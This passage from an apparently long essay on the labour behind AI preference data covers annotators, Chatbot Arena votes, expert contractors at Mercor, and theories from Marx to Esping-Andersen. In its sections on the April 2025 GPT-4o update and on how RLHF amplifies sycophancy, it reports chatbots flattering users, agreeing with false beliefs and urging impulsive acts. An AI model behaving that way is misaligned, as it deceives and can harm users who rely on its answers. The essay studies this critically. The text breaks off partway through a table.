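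The effect of replacing annotators with a model that produces preference labels depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. Where their role is extension, a model that applies the guidelines more consistently is an improvement, and Anthropic's harmlessness labels are a plausible example. Where their role is evidence, an AI label is only a prediction of what people prefer, and someone has to check it against real people. Where their role is authority, a model cannot replace them, however accurately it predicts the public's votes.

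### More than cost-cutting?

The evidence supports prediction 5 fairly well. Paid workers submit chatbot output, at least in written work, and developers use AI judges in place of annotators. But ordinary economics also predicts both. The example of the stone-breaking machine does not distinguish the theories either, since an economist would also expect employers to mechanise less where wages are low.

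Marx links the adulteration of bread to sellers who compete by underpaying and overworking their men. If the same is true of labelling, copied labels should be most common at the vendors with the lowest prices and worst conditions. If annotators copy because their effort is hidden, copying should occur wherever it is easy and hard to detect, including in well-paid work. The Bulba project fits the hidden-effort explanation better, but one project is not enough to decide between the two. Researchers would need to compare copying rates across vendors while accounting for the type of task.

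Marx describes machinery as a way to cut costs, but also as the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes. He quotes the inventor James Nasmyth, who brought in self-acting machine tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851 and cut his workforce from 1,500 to 750. If AI judges serve the same purpose, we would expect developers to adopt them faster when annotators organise, even if the judges are no cheaper or better. Bai and colleagues wanted more precise control over the chatbot's behaviour, but do not mention controlling annotators.

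Marx thought that employers use machines to weaken workers' bargaining power as well as to save money. A union that wins higher pay gives the developer a financial reason to switch to model output, so the best test of Marx's view would be a campaign over something that costs the developer little, such as the right to question a guideline. If the developer then replaced those annotators sooner than similar annotators who had not organised, that would be evidence for his view.

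## Arena votes and ChatGPT thumbs: preferences given without pay

People also judge chatbots without pay. They vote on comparison sites and click thumbs up or down under an answer, and in 2023 thousands of volunteers built a preference dataset. If selling a judgement lowers its quality, these judgements should be better than those of paid annotators.

An annotator sells labour-power, the capacity to work, but a company can also sell a judgement that somebody gave it for free. That judgement is then a commodity in Marx's sense, even though the person who made it sold nothing. Marx's arguments about pace, pay and dependence apply only to people who sell labour-power.

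| Who judges | Do they sell labour-power? | Does anyone sell the judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's annotator | Yes | Yes |
| A visitor to Chatbot Arena | No | Yes |
| A ChatGPT user who clicks a thumb | No | No, OpenAI uses it itself |
| An OpenAssistant volunteer | No | No, the dataset is free |

### Free votes, paid reports

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported more than 240,000 votes after several months. The site ranks models from these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used for reward models, but it scores each model rather than each answer.

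The organisers later formed a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. In September 2025 it began selling developers a service, AI Evaluations, that measures how well their models do with its visitors. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. The analyst firm Sacra says that revenue grows with the number of votes and prompts that customers run through the site. LMArena reported over two million votes a month when it launched the service. At that rate, $100 million a year is about $4 a vote, within the range Lambert gives for a human label bought from a vendor. Customers are also paying for analysis, but none of the money goes to the voters.

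Voters get free access to the newest models, often before their general release, according to Felicis, an investor in Arena. Casilli would probably see their voting as another case of productive work disguised as casual activity. But voters can leave whenever they like, and nobody times them or rejects their votes. Arena can sell the votes without any of the control that a vendor has over annotators.

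### What voters like

Visitors to Chatbot Arena like long answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style features to the ranking formula, so that length got a score of its own, as each model does. They measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra words count for much more between short answers than between long ones. Of the features they tried, length had by far the largest effect. Once they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

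LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added emojis and tone to the features analyzed. Length still had more than five times the effect of any other feature. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them.

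Voters may have been right to prefer the longer answers in these figures, because a longer answer may contain more of what the visitor needed. The analysis is observational, since nobody lengthened answers at random while keeping their content the same. Surge AI, which is much harsher, checked 500 votes, disagreed with 52%, and accuses voters of rewarding formatting and emojis over accuracy. Surge sells paid human data, so it has an interest in finding free data bad. Disagreement is also common among careful people, as it was between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. In LMArena's analysis, the number of emojis made almost no difference after controlling for length and tone.

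Arena votes count against the idea that the market creates shared preferences for style. Visitors favoured long answers more than a year before anyone sold reports based on their votes, and they voted without a time limit. Paid annotators show a similar preference. A vendor's time limit might strengthen it, but people evidently favour long answers without one.

### Testing 27 versions in private

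Developers can also use Arena to choose which version of a model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. It argued that a few favoured companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

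Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result, because that score probably reflects luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, but a company can exploit that uncertainty by keeping the higher score. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead would make a model appear likely to win about 53% of votes against one that is equally good.

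The two sides disagree about how much this matters in practice. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also denies favouritism, saying any provider may test several versions if the site has capacity. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes had arrived.

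New votes remove luck from a model's score but not the effect of a preference that voters share. If Meta chose among 27 versions by their Arena scores, it was selecting for whatever visitors like, including length and cheerfulness. LMArena says it is good that the site helps providers find their best models, which is fair if developers want what visitors like. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking once LMArena adjusted for style and tone.

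Arena data can have a similar effect in training. When Singh and colleagues drew 70% of a model's training data from Arena, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted.

### The flattering GPT-4o

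On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI already combined several rewards, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been holding flattery in check. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.1 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.3 lower on the thumbs reward. The honest answer wins overall if the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, but loses at 30%.

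OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The company changed other things in the same update, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not say how much each change contributed. The thumbs are therefore a likely cause of the flattery, but their effect can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks also relied on users. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. People who share the taste that shaped a model will probably approve of it when they check it.

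OpenAI paid the people who noticed a problem, but they were also experts who knew its written standards for the model, so their pay may have had nothing to do with it. Users' complaints helped too, since OpenAI monitored feedback after the release and within two days judged that the model was not behaving as intended. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records only the immediate reaction of a user, who may enjoy praise for a bad business plan and regret it a month later.

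### How training enlarges a taste for agreement

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, which reverses the relationship in prediction 4, where an annotator does this for the vendor.

Paid annotators make the same error as unpaid users when they reward answers for agreeing with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of the data that Anthropic bought from crowdworkers in 2022. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, and training against models of those preferences sometimes made chatbots less truthful.

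Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but I'm not sure." One answer agrees and another corrects the mistake. If 55% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer, the reward model scores it 0.20 higher. Training at moderate pressure (λ = 0.1) then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A chatbot that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree about 65% of the time afterwards. If only 45% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer, the same training reduces agreement to about 3%.

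When there are many possible answers, the spread of their scores matters. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(score/λ) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Under gentle training this is nearly the same as comparing average scores, but under strong training a few very high scores can determine the outcome.

Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 0.5. Of the answers that agree with the user, nine in ten score 0.3 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 0.9, so they average only 0.36. If the chatbot starts by agreeing half the time, gentle training (λ = 1) lowers that to 47%, but moderate training raises it to 85%, and nearly all of those agreeing answers are the charming kind. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected flattery to decline.

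Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several chatbot answers produced more agreement as the number of candidates grew, while on the others it produced less. The 30 to 40% figure is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would flatter people in ordinary use, because it covers only prompts that contain a mistake and the researchers requested both kinds of answer.

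Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people reward agreement. A rater may know that the user is wrong but feel that agreeing is kinder, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, people should be more lenient towards answers that agree with them when they wrote the prompt, because someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will also mark down an answer that corrects this. They therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers.

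Nobody has tested this conjecture, but it would put some paid workers in the same group as unpaid users. Arena visitors and ChatGPT users judge answers to their own prompts, as did Anthropic's paid crowdworkers, who held the conversations themselves. InstructGPT's contractors were also paid, but they mostly ranked answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers. If the conjecture is right, a developer could reduce sycophancy by having someone other than the prompt's author judge each comparison, whether or not it pays that person.

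Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't change the labels. The developer lowers the score of every answer that endorses a mistake by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the Sydney example this penalty is 0.20, the size of the agreeing answer's lead. But agreement is hard to detect because it can be as subtle as leaving out an inconvenient fact, and a chatbot may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

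### OpenAssistant and HelpSteer2

OpenAssistant comes closer to a direct comparison with paid work, because its volunteers did much the same job as paid annotators. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 13,500 volunteers who wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. Some wrote prompts, others wrote the chatbot's replies, and others ranked those replies. The organisers released everything for free.

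The following year, NVIDIA released HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. The company bought ratings of about 10,000 pairs of answers through Scale AI, with at least three annotators for each answer. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset and on older ones, including OpenAssistant's. The model trained on HelpSteer2 did clearly better on the RewardBench test than the one trained on OpenAssistant's volunteer data.

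This result counts against the simplest claim, that unpaid judgements make better reward models, but it can't isolate the effect of payment because the datasets differed in other ways. Chatbots wrote most of HelpSteer2's answers, and developers use reward models to score chatbot answers, whereas volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's. NVIDIA could also learn from a year of others' experience and pay for repeated ratings. OpenAssistant's volunteers were also an unusual group. Nearly nine in ten survey respondents were men, and the respondents' median age was 26.

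### What a wage lets the buyer ask for

Users differ from annotators in more than pay. They know what they wanted from an answer, while an annotator reading a stranger's prompt has to guess. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and then they can't easily tell a correct reply from a confident mistake. Only some users click a thumb, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Arena voters are also self-selected, since they chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots.

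Paying a wage also gives the buyer the right to instruct annotators. NVIDIA could require a science degree, and OpenAI could tell contractors to put truthfulness first. Either could have told annotators to check every claim and mark down flattery, which nobody can require of a visitor voting for fun. For Marx, this power to direct work is part of what workers give up when they sell their labour-power. It is also the developer's main way of getting judgements that differ from people's first reactions. A paid annotator instructed to correct for flattery may produce a better label than an unpaid user who enjoys being flattered.

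That advantage depends on the buyer using its authority well. The same authority allows a vendor to impose a five-minute limit or punish an annotator for disagreeing with a reviewer. Unpaid voters don't face those pressures, but they also vote without the guidelines and checks. Comparing paid and unpaid data therefore can't separate these effects from the effect of payment itself. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to ask people for the same judgements under the same conditions and choose at random which of them to pay.

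### Titmuss and the price of blood

The best-known version of that question is about blood. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, compared Britain, where people gave blood for nothing, with the United States, where many sold it. He argued that payment discourages people who would have given out of generosity, an effect now called motivation crowding-out. Payment also attracts people who need money and so have a reason to hide an illness. Paid blood carried hepatitis more often, and hospitals had no reliable way to test for it, just as buyers of preference labels cannot see the quality of what they are buying.

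Later experiments give his first argument mixed support. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson invited Swedish students to become blood donors, offering some of them 50 kronor, about $7. Among women, 52% went ahead when offered no payment, 30% when offered payment, and 53% when they could give the money to charity. Payment made no significant difference among men.

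The results from the United States are less favourable to Titmuss. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran an experiment with gift cards. Rewards attracted more donors, and larger rewards attracted even more, without raising the share who were ineligible to give. But many of the extra donors had moved from nearby drives that offered no reward.

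Blood donation is an imperfect guide to preference labelling, because a donor's motive doesn't change what is in the blood. Payment can affect who gives blood, but it can also lead an annotator to read less carefully or report a different preference. Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) is closer to annotation in this respect. Students in the study answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. All of them received a fee for taking part, and some also earned a bonus for each correct answer. Students with no bonus got about 28 right, those with a tiny bonus about 23, and those with a larger one about 34. A token payment per label could therefore be worse than none, although the test questions had right answers and most comparisons of chatbots don't.

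None of these experiments involved people who depended on the payment. Titmuss worried especially about donors who sold blood because they were poor, and their equivalent in the data market is an annotator who can't afford to lose the next task. We can learn little about either group from offering gift cards to people who might have given blood anyway.

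## Mercor's professionals: high pay and insecure work

Arena's visitors judge answers without pay, but few of them could say whether a contract clause is enforceable or a dose is safe. AI developers now pay professionals for such judgements. The best-known vendor is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025, and *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that it has since raised another $250 million. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) puts its workforce at about 30,000, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths.

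Vendors advertise up to $400 an hour for some lawyers, nearly as much as the median respondent to the union survey earned in a week. These rates seem to count against prediction 1, that pay falls where annotators are easily replaced. But many of these jobs can end suddenly, so they are also relevant to prediction 6, that security of income matters more than the hourly rate.

The fullest account of the work is Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March. Other sites have reprinted and translated it, so several apparently separate stories rest on the same interviews. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms for fear of retaliation. Like the union survey, their accounts describe practices in detail but can't show how common those practices are.

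### Stumpers, model answers and rubrics

Dzieza traces the demand for professionals to developers' worry that progress was stalling. Training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were often unreliable. Programming was the exception, because software could check the results. Developers therefore set out to create tests for other professions.

On many projects, a professional first finds a "stumper", a request that the developer's model can't yet handle. The professional then writes a rubric for it, and sometimes a "golden output", the answer an expert would give. Other workers check the rubric or use it to grade answers, and some write out each step of the reasoning for a model to imitate. In larger exercises, teams of bankers or consultants invent a company and produce a hundred or more documents for it. Another team then uses the documents to devise harder requests.

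Vendors also still sell comparisons. Ranking models' answers was one of the tasks Mercor's contractors did on Musen, a project for Meta, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*.

Mercor (2026) says it bills developers "for access to the best global talent", which in Marx's terms is closer to selling labour-power than to selling labels. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, a client would pay between $129 and $150 for an hour that earns the contractor $90, and Mercor's costs and profit would come out of the difference.

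### From a lawyer's judgement to a score

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to write a letter for a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit, and gets two versions. One is polished but cites a court case that doesn't exist. The other is plain and accurate but omits any question about what the landlord deducted. The lawyer prefers the plain letter, and a preference label would record only that choice. To write a rubric, the lawyer has to turn the reasons for the choice into criteria and give each one points.

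| Criterion | Points | Polished letter | Plain letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the amount and when the tenancy ended | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the correct legal deadline for repayment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks for a written list of deductions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is firm without being abusive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a law or court case | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| **Total out of 9** | | **4 (44%)** | **7 (78%)** |

An AI judge can then score new letters by these criteria, and the developer can use the percentage as the reward. OpenAI's public medical test, *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kind of scoring. For that test, 262 physicians helped write criteria, each worth from −10 to 10 points, for 5,000 conversations.

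The choice of points can decide which answer wins. If the lawyer deducted only one point for an invented case, the polished letter would score 89% and come first. The developer averages a careless annotator's preference label with many others. But a rubric may have a single author, and a mistake in it affects the score of every answer to that request unless a reviewer catches it.

### Advertised rates and earnings

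The $400 figure comes from a Bloomberg report that other outlets repeated in October 2026. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites Bloomberg's examples of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physics specialists and $120 for software engineers.

Pay varies between platforms. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found in early December 2026 that the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. This category mixes very different jobs, but pay also varies widely within single professions. Platform medians ranged from $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law, though some of those platforms hire in different countries.

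Workers can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours of work they will get. Horgan (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, quotes an email in which Mercor invited him to apply for generalist work. Most contracts of that kind had paid $40 to $70 an hour, but Mercor warned that joining the pool "does not guarantee immediate work".

Mercor gives its average contracted rate as $90 an hour and its daily payouts as over $4 million. Divided among 30,000 contractors, that is roughly $930 a week each, or just over ten hours' work at $90 an hour. One of its listings, *Expert Model Trainer*, is for 15 to 20 hours a week. In late 2025 Mercor said it paid over $1.5 million a day to a similar number of contractors, or only about $350 a week each.

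Individual earnings vary widely around these averages. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week. Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month and a linguist who had found no work for five months.

### Marx on the price of skill

Marx treats skilled labour as "multiplied simple labour", so that one hour of a skilled person's work might count as three hours of work that almost anyone could do. In the first chapter of *Capital* he says a social process sets this ratio without the producers noticing. Later he connects the ratio with training, because skilled labour-power takes more labour to produce. He adds in a footnote that the distinction between skilled and simple labour rests partly on illusion or convention.

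Training costs alone are unlikely to explain $400 an hour. A lawyer might train for seven years and then work for 33. Even if each year of training takes three years of labour, including the teachers', spreading those 21 years over the lawyer's career adds about 64% to each working hour. If simple annotation pays $16 an hour, the lawyer's rate should then be about $26.

The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk raised a more basic objection in *Karl Marx and the Close of His System* (1896). He argued that if the market sets the ratio between skilled and simple labour, Marx is using prices to work out the values that are supposed to explain prices.

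A simpler explanation of the $400 is that lawyers have other well-paid work and won't annotate for much less than they can earn from clients. That fits the reasoning behind prediction 1, since pay would then depend on people's alternatives as well as their skill.

### How long scarcity lasts

High rates for lawyers don't refute prediction 1, because that prediction concerns people who are easy to replace. The Musen project is a more direct test. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak. Mercor ended it in November 2025, although it had recently told contractors that the work would last until the end of the year. It soon offered them a project called Nova at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. A contractor who joined Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same.

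Thousands of people joined Nova despite the 24% pay cut. Mercor promised in an email that the work would be steadier and the cap on hours higher, but someone who had worked 40 hours a week on Musen would need to work 52.5 on Nova to earn as much. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, and a supervisor wrote that people already on the project in states where this was the case could continue if they wished. Meta may have wanted to spend less, but Mercor could pass a cut on to workers only because enough people would accept it. Mercor called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" without saying which details were wrong, and said it had always described the work as temporary.

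A professional's skill can also stop being scarce as models improve. The linguist Dzieza interviewed had submitted three or four rubrics a week for a year. By late 2025 the models could answer nearly everything he tried, and he was lucky to complete one. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. The openings he found afterwards were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

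Confidentiality makes experienced annotators easier to replace too. Contractors are allowed to describe their projects only in general terms, so they can't use a good record with one vendor to bargain with the next. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this confidentiality gives AI developers their power over prices.

Overall demand for expertise could still last for years. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that the benchmarks in its index cover only 924 of 18,797 tasks in American occupations. On a legal benchmark that Mercor built with the legal AI company Harvey, the best model listed scores 27.4%. Mercor gains when developers want more expert data, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps. Still, they suggest that vendors will keep looking for new kinds of expert after the linguists run out of work.

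Mercor's average rates show no clear decline. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the average at $95 an hour in September 2025. EconoTimes reports $110 for October 2026, while the company's website lists $90. An average can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If half of a workforce earns $20 an hour and the other half $100, the average is $60, and dismissing half of the lower-paid group raises it to $73. Something like this was happening in late 2025, when Scale cut a team of generalists and Elon Musk's xAI dismissed more than 500 annotators to concentrate on specialists.

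### Braverman and the transfer of knowledge

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) explains how employers can make skilled workers easier to replace. His main example is Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who studied factory work in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Taylor's machinists knew more about cutting metal than their managers did, which gave them some control over the pace of work. Taylor wanted managers to gather this knowledge, reduce it to rules and return it to the workers as detailed instructions. Managers would then do the planning, and the employer could hire lower-paid workers to carry out the steps.

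Writing a rubric transfers knowledge in much the same way. It turns the lawyer's sense of a good letter into five criteria that a lower-paid worker or an AI judge can apply. Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers*, a summary of a Bloomberg feature from April 2026, likewise describes Mercor's recruits breaking their jobs into step-by-step tasks.

Taylor's machinists had a reason to hide what they knew, since they expected that revealing it would lead to faster work and lower piece rates. Mercor's professionals sell their knowledge, usually to a company other than their regular employer. A lawyer who refuses will not protect the profession if another lawyer writes the rubric instead. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that whole professions could be caught in such a race to the bottom. He compared them to self-employed weavers, whom machines forced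 into factories, where they worked longer hours for less money.

Braverman's account fits less well where experts can't put what they know into rules. The tenant in the example may need the landlord's goodwill, so a good lawyer might advise a phone call instead of a letter. None of the five criteria would reward that advice. The lawyer could add a sixth criterion, but only after thinking of the problem.

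### Paused projects and shorter targets

Katya, a former journalist, enjoyed her first Mercor project, but Mercor paused it two days after she started and then cancelled it. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before an introductory video call. A later project was much like the first, but she also had to find stumpers in the same amount of time and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described rising demands, tighter time limits and falling pay. Other platforms also offer short contracts. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter reports completing 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months.

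Some of this insecurity comes from the way developers buy data. A developer orders a batch of, say, chemistry problems and pauses the project to see how they affect its model. It may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer to produce. The vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or asks people to work faster. Or the developer may decide that it has enough chemistry problems, and the vendor then has no more work for the chemists.

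Mercor tracks contractors' computer activity with software called Insightful, and can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Chris, a television writer with no other income, began switching Insightful off while he read instructions or when he exceeded the target time, and worked those hours unpaid. This may have protected the quality of his work, but it also gave Mercor false information about how long the work took. If a five-hour task is recorded as three and a half hours, a shorter target will look reasonable.

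Vendors say they need monitoring to record hours and stop people using AI, but tight targets can encourage the cheating that monitoring is meant to prevent. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked chatbots how to write a request they would fail, and used another chatbot to make the result sound human. This is the most direct link in these accounts between working conditions and the data, though it is one person's story. It also suggests that time pressure can lead even well-qualified people to make the substitution described in prediction 5.

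A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that its projects can extend, pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. This addresses the charge of broken promises better than it does the complaints about falling rates and unpaid hours.

Dzieza counted three class actions against Mercor in six months, all alleging that it wrongly treats workers as independent contractors. In *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, Koo (2026) reports another, filed in Texas that May. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a similar claim against Surge.

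Mercor also faced at least seven lawsuits after a data breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs say Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor denies wrongdoing, The Jerusalem Post reports.

### Dependence at $100 an hour

Suppose two annotators' households each need $4,000 a month. One annotator earns $100 an hour for 20 hours a week, but has work in only six weeks out of every 13. That brings in $12,000 a quarter, which covers the household's costs but leaves nothing for a longer gap in work. The other earns $20 an hour for ten hours a week and has a pension that covers the household's costs. The first annotator earns far more from annotation but is much less able to refuse a bad task.

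Esping-Andersen would look at where the second annotator's other income comes from. A state pension would count as decommodification. A partner's salary would leave the annotator just as free to refuse the task, but the household would still depend on someone's job. Independent contractors generally cannot claim unemployment benefit when a project ends, however high their rate.

Horgan has a university salary and Social Security, the US public pension, so he could treat the offer of $40 to $70 an hour as an ethical question about helping an industry he dislikes. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother whom Dzieza interviewed, also had doubts about training AI, but she needed the money and worked into the evening whenever tasks appeared. One Musen contractor told Business Insider that people had wanted to boycott the lower rate but could not afford to.

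These cases support the part of prediction 6 about refusing bad terms. But they include no comparison of people on equal rates with different degrees of security, and many of the workers had lower pay as well as uncertain hours. Katya's choice is more revealing, because she applied for a minimum-wage job at a coffee shop in the hope of regular hours. She was still waiting for those hours when she got a message that one of her projects had resumed.

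### Whether experts' rubrics train better models

Developers' spending is indirect evidence that expert data helps, because they test batches before ordering more and have presumably found some useful. But they keep the results private, and Lambert describes developers paying for labels they never use, so a purchase is weak evidence of quality.

*HealthBench* suggests that experts may be more useful for judging answers than for writing them. Answers that physicians wrote without AI scored lower than those of OpenAI's models. When physicians were shown the models' answers, they could improve on those from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. However, the physicians' answers were often shorter, and the criteria reward completeness, so the scores may understate their medical judgement.

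There is some evidence that rubrics improve training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. Scoring its answers against rubrics worked better than asking an AI judge for a single overall rating. But another AI model wrote most of the rubrics, and it wrote better ones when it had a reference answer to work from. Expert knowledge may therefore matter even when no expert writes the criteria, which would make it easier to pay for fewer hours of professionals' work.

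To measure what expertise adds, researchers could ask lawyers and laypeople to write rubrics for the same requests, giving both groups the same pay and time. They could train one model on each set of rubrics and have other lawyers judge the models' answers without knowing which model produced which. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of an expensive rubric's benefit comes from the lawyer's knowledge and how much from having any careful checklist.

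No published study appears to have measured how insecurity affects experts' labels or rubrics. Vendors could start by studying project pauses, since developers often pause projects for reasons unrelated to any contractor's performance. A vendor could ask contractors whose project had just paused, and similar contractors whose project was still running, to write rubrics for the same requests. Independent experts would then check whether each rubric ranked a set of answers correctly. If dependence on this work harms the data, a pause should reduce rubric accuracy most among contractors with no other income, including those earning $100 an hour.

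## Cooperatives, unions and platform law: less dependence on the next task

Mercor's professionals could earn $100 an hour and still be unable to refuse a bad task, because they had no other income to pay the rent when a project stopped. Esping-Andersen's term "decommodification" refers to how far people can live acceptably without relying on the market. Here it concerns what these workers live on between projects.

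### How Esping-Andersen measured it

Esping-Andersen compared pensions, sickness benefit and unemployment benefit in 18 rich countries in 1980. For sickness and unemployment benefit, he recorded how much of a standard worker's normal pay the benefit replaced, how long someone had to have worked to qualify, how many days they waited for the first payment, and how many weeks payments could last. For pensions, he used the minimum and standard pension as shares of normal pay, the years of contributions required, and the share of the cost that workers paid.

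A country scored one, two or three points on each item, depending on how it compared with the other countries. Replacement rates counted double, because he thought they mattered most to whether people could choose not to work. He then multiplied each programme's total by the share of people it covered. A sickness benefit with three points for replacement and two for each of the other three items would total 12 (2 × 3 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 10.8 if it covered 90% of workers. The three programmes together came to 13.0 for Australia, 13.8 for the United States and 39.1 for Sweden.

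Coverage matters most for annotators. The standard worker in the index was an employee, and freelancers gain nothing from a generous benefit they cannot claim. A country's overall score is therefore a poor guide to a freelancer's position, so the table lists each item separately for a self-employed annotator in the United States and in Denmark.

| Item | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pension | Normally requires about ten years of contributions | Depends on years of residence |
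| Sickness: who qualifies | No federal benefit, though some states offer cover | People self-employed for about six months |
| Sickness: wait | No benefit | Two weeks, or less with voluntary insurance |
| Sickness: income replaced | None | Based on past profits, up to a cap |
| Unemployment: who qualifies | Normally employees only | Members of an insurance fund with enough past earnings |
| Unemployment: income replaced | None | Up to 90% of past earnings, up to a cap |

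The Danish annotator is much better protected, but only if they choose to join the unemployment fund, and they normally have to close their business before claiming, so a paused project would not qualify them. Even a strong welfare state insures people better against losing an occupation than against the gaps between Mercor's projects.

From 2020 until September 2021, the US federal government paid unemployment benefit to self-employed people, though around twenty states withdrew from the scheme a few months early. Crowdworkers were labelling data throughout, so a platform that knew where they lived could compare their accuracy before and after the early withdrawals, in the states that withdrew and the states that stayed. No published study appears to have done this.

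### Which reforms count

People who want to improve annotators' conditions propose several different things, and only some of them are decommodification in Esping-Andersen's sense.

| Reform | What it gives an annotator | Is it decommodification? |
|---|---|---|
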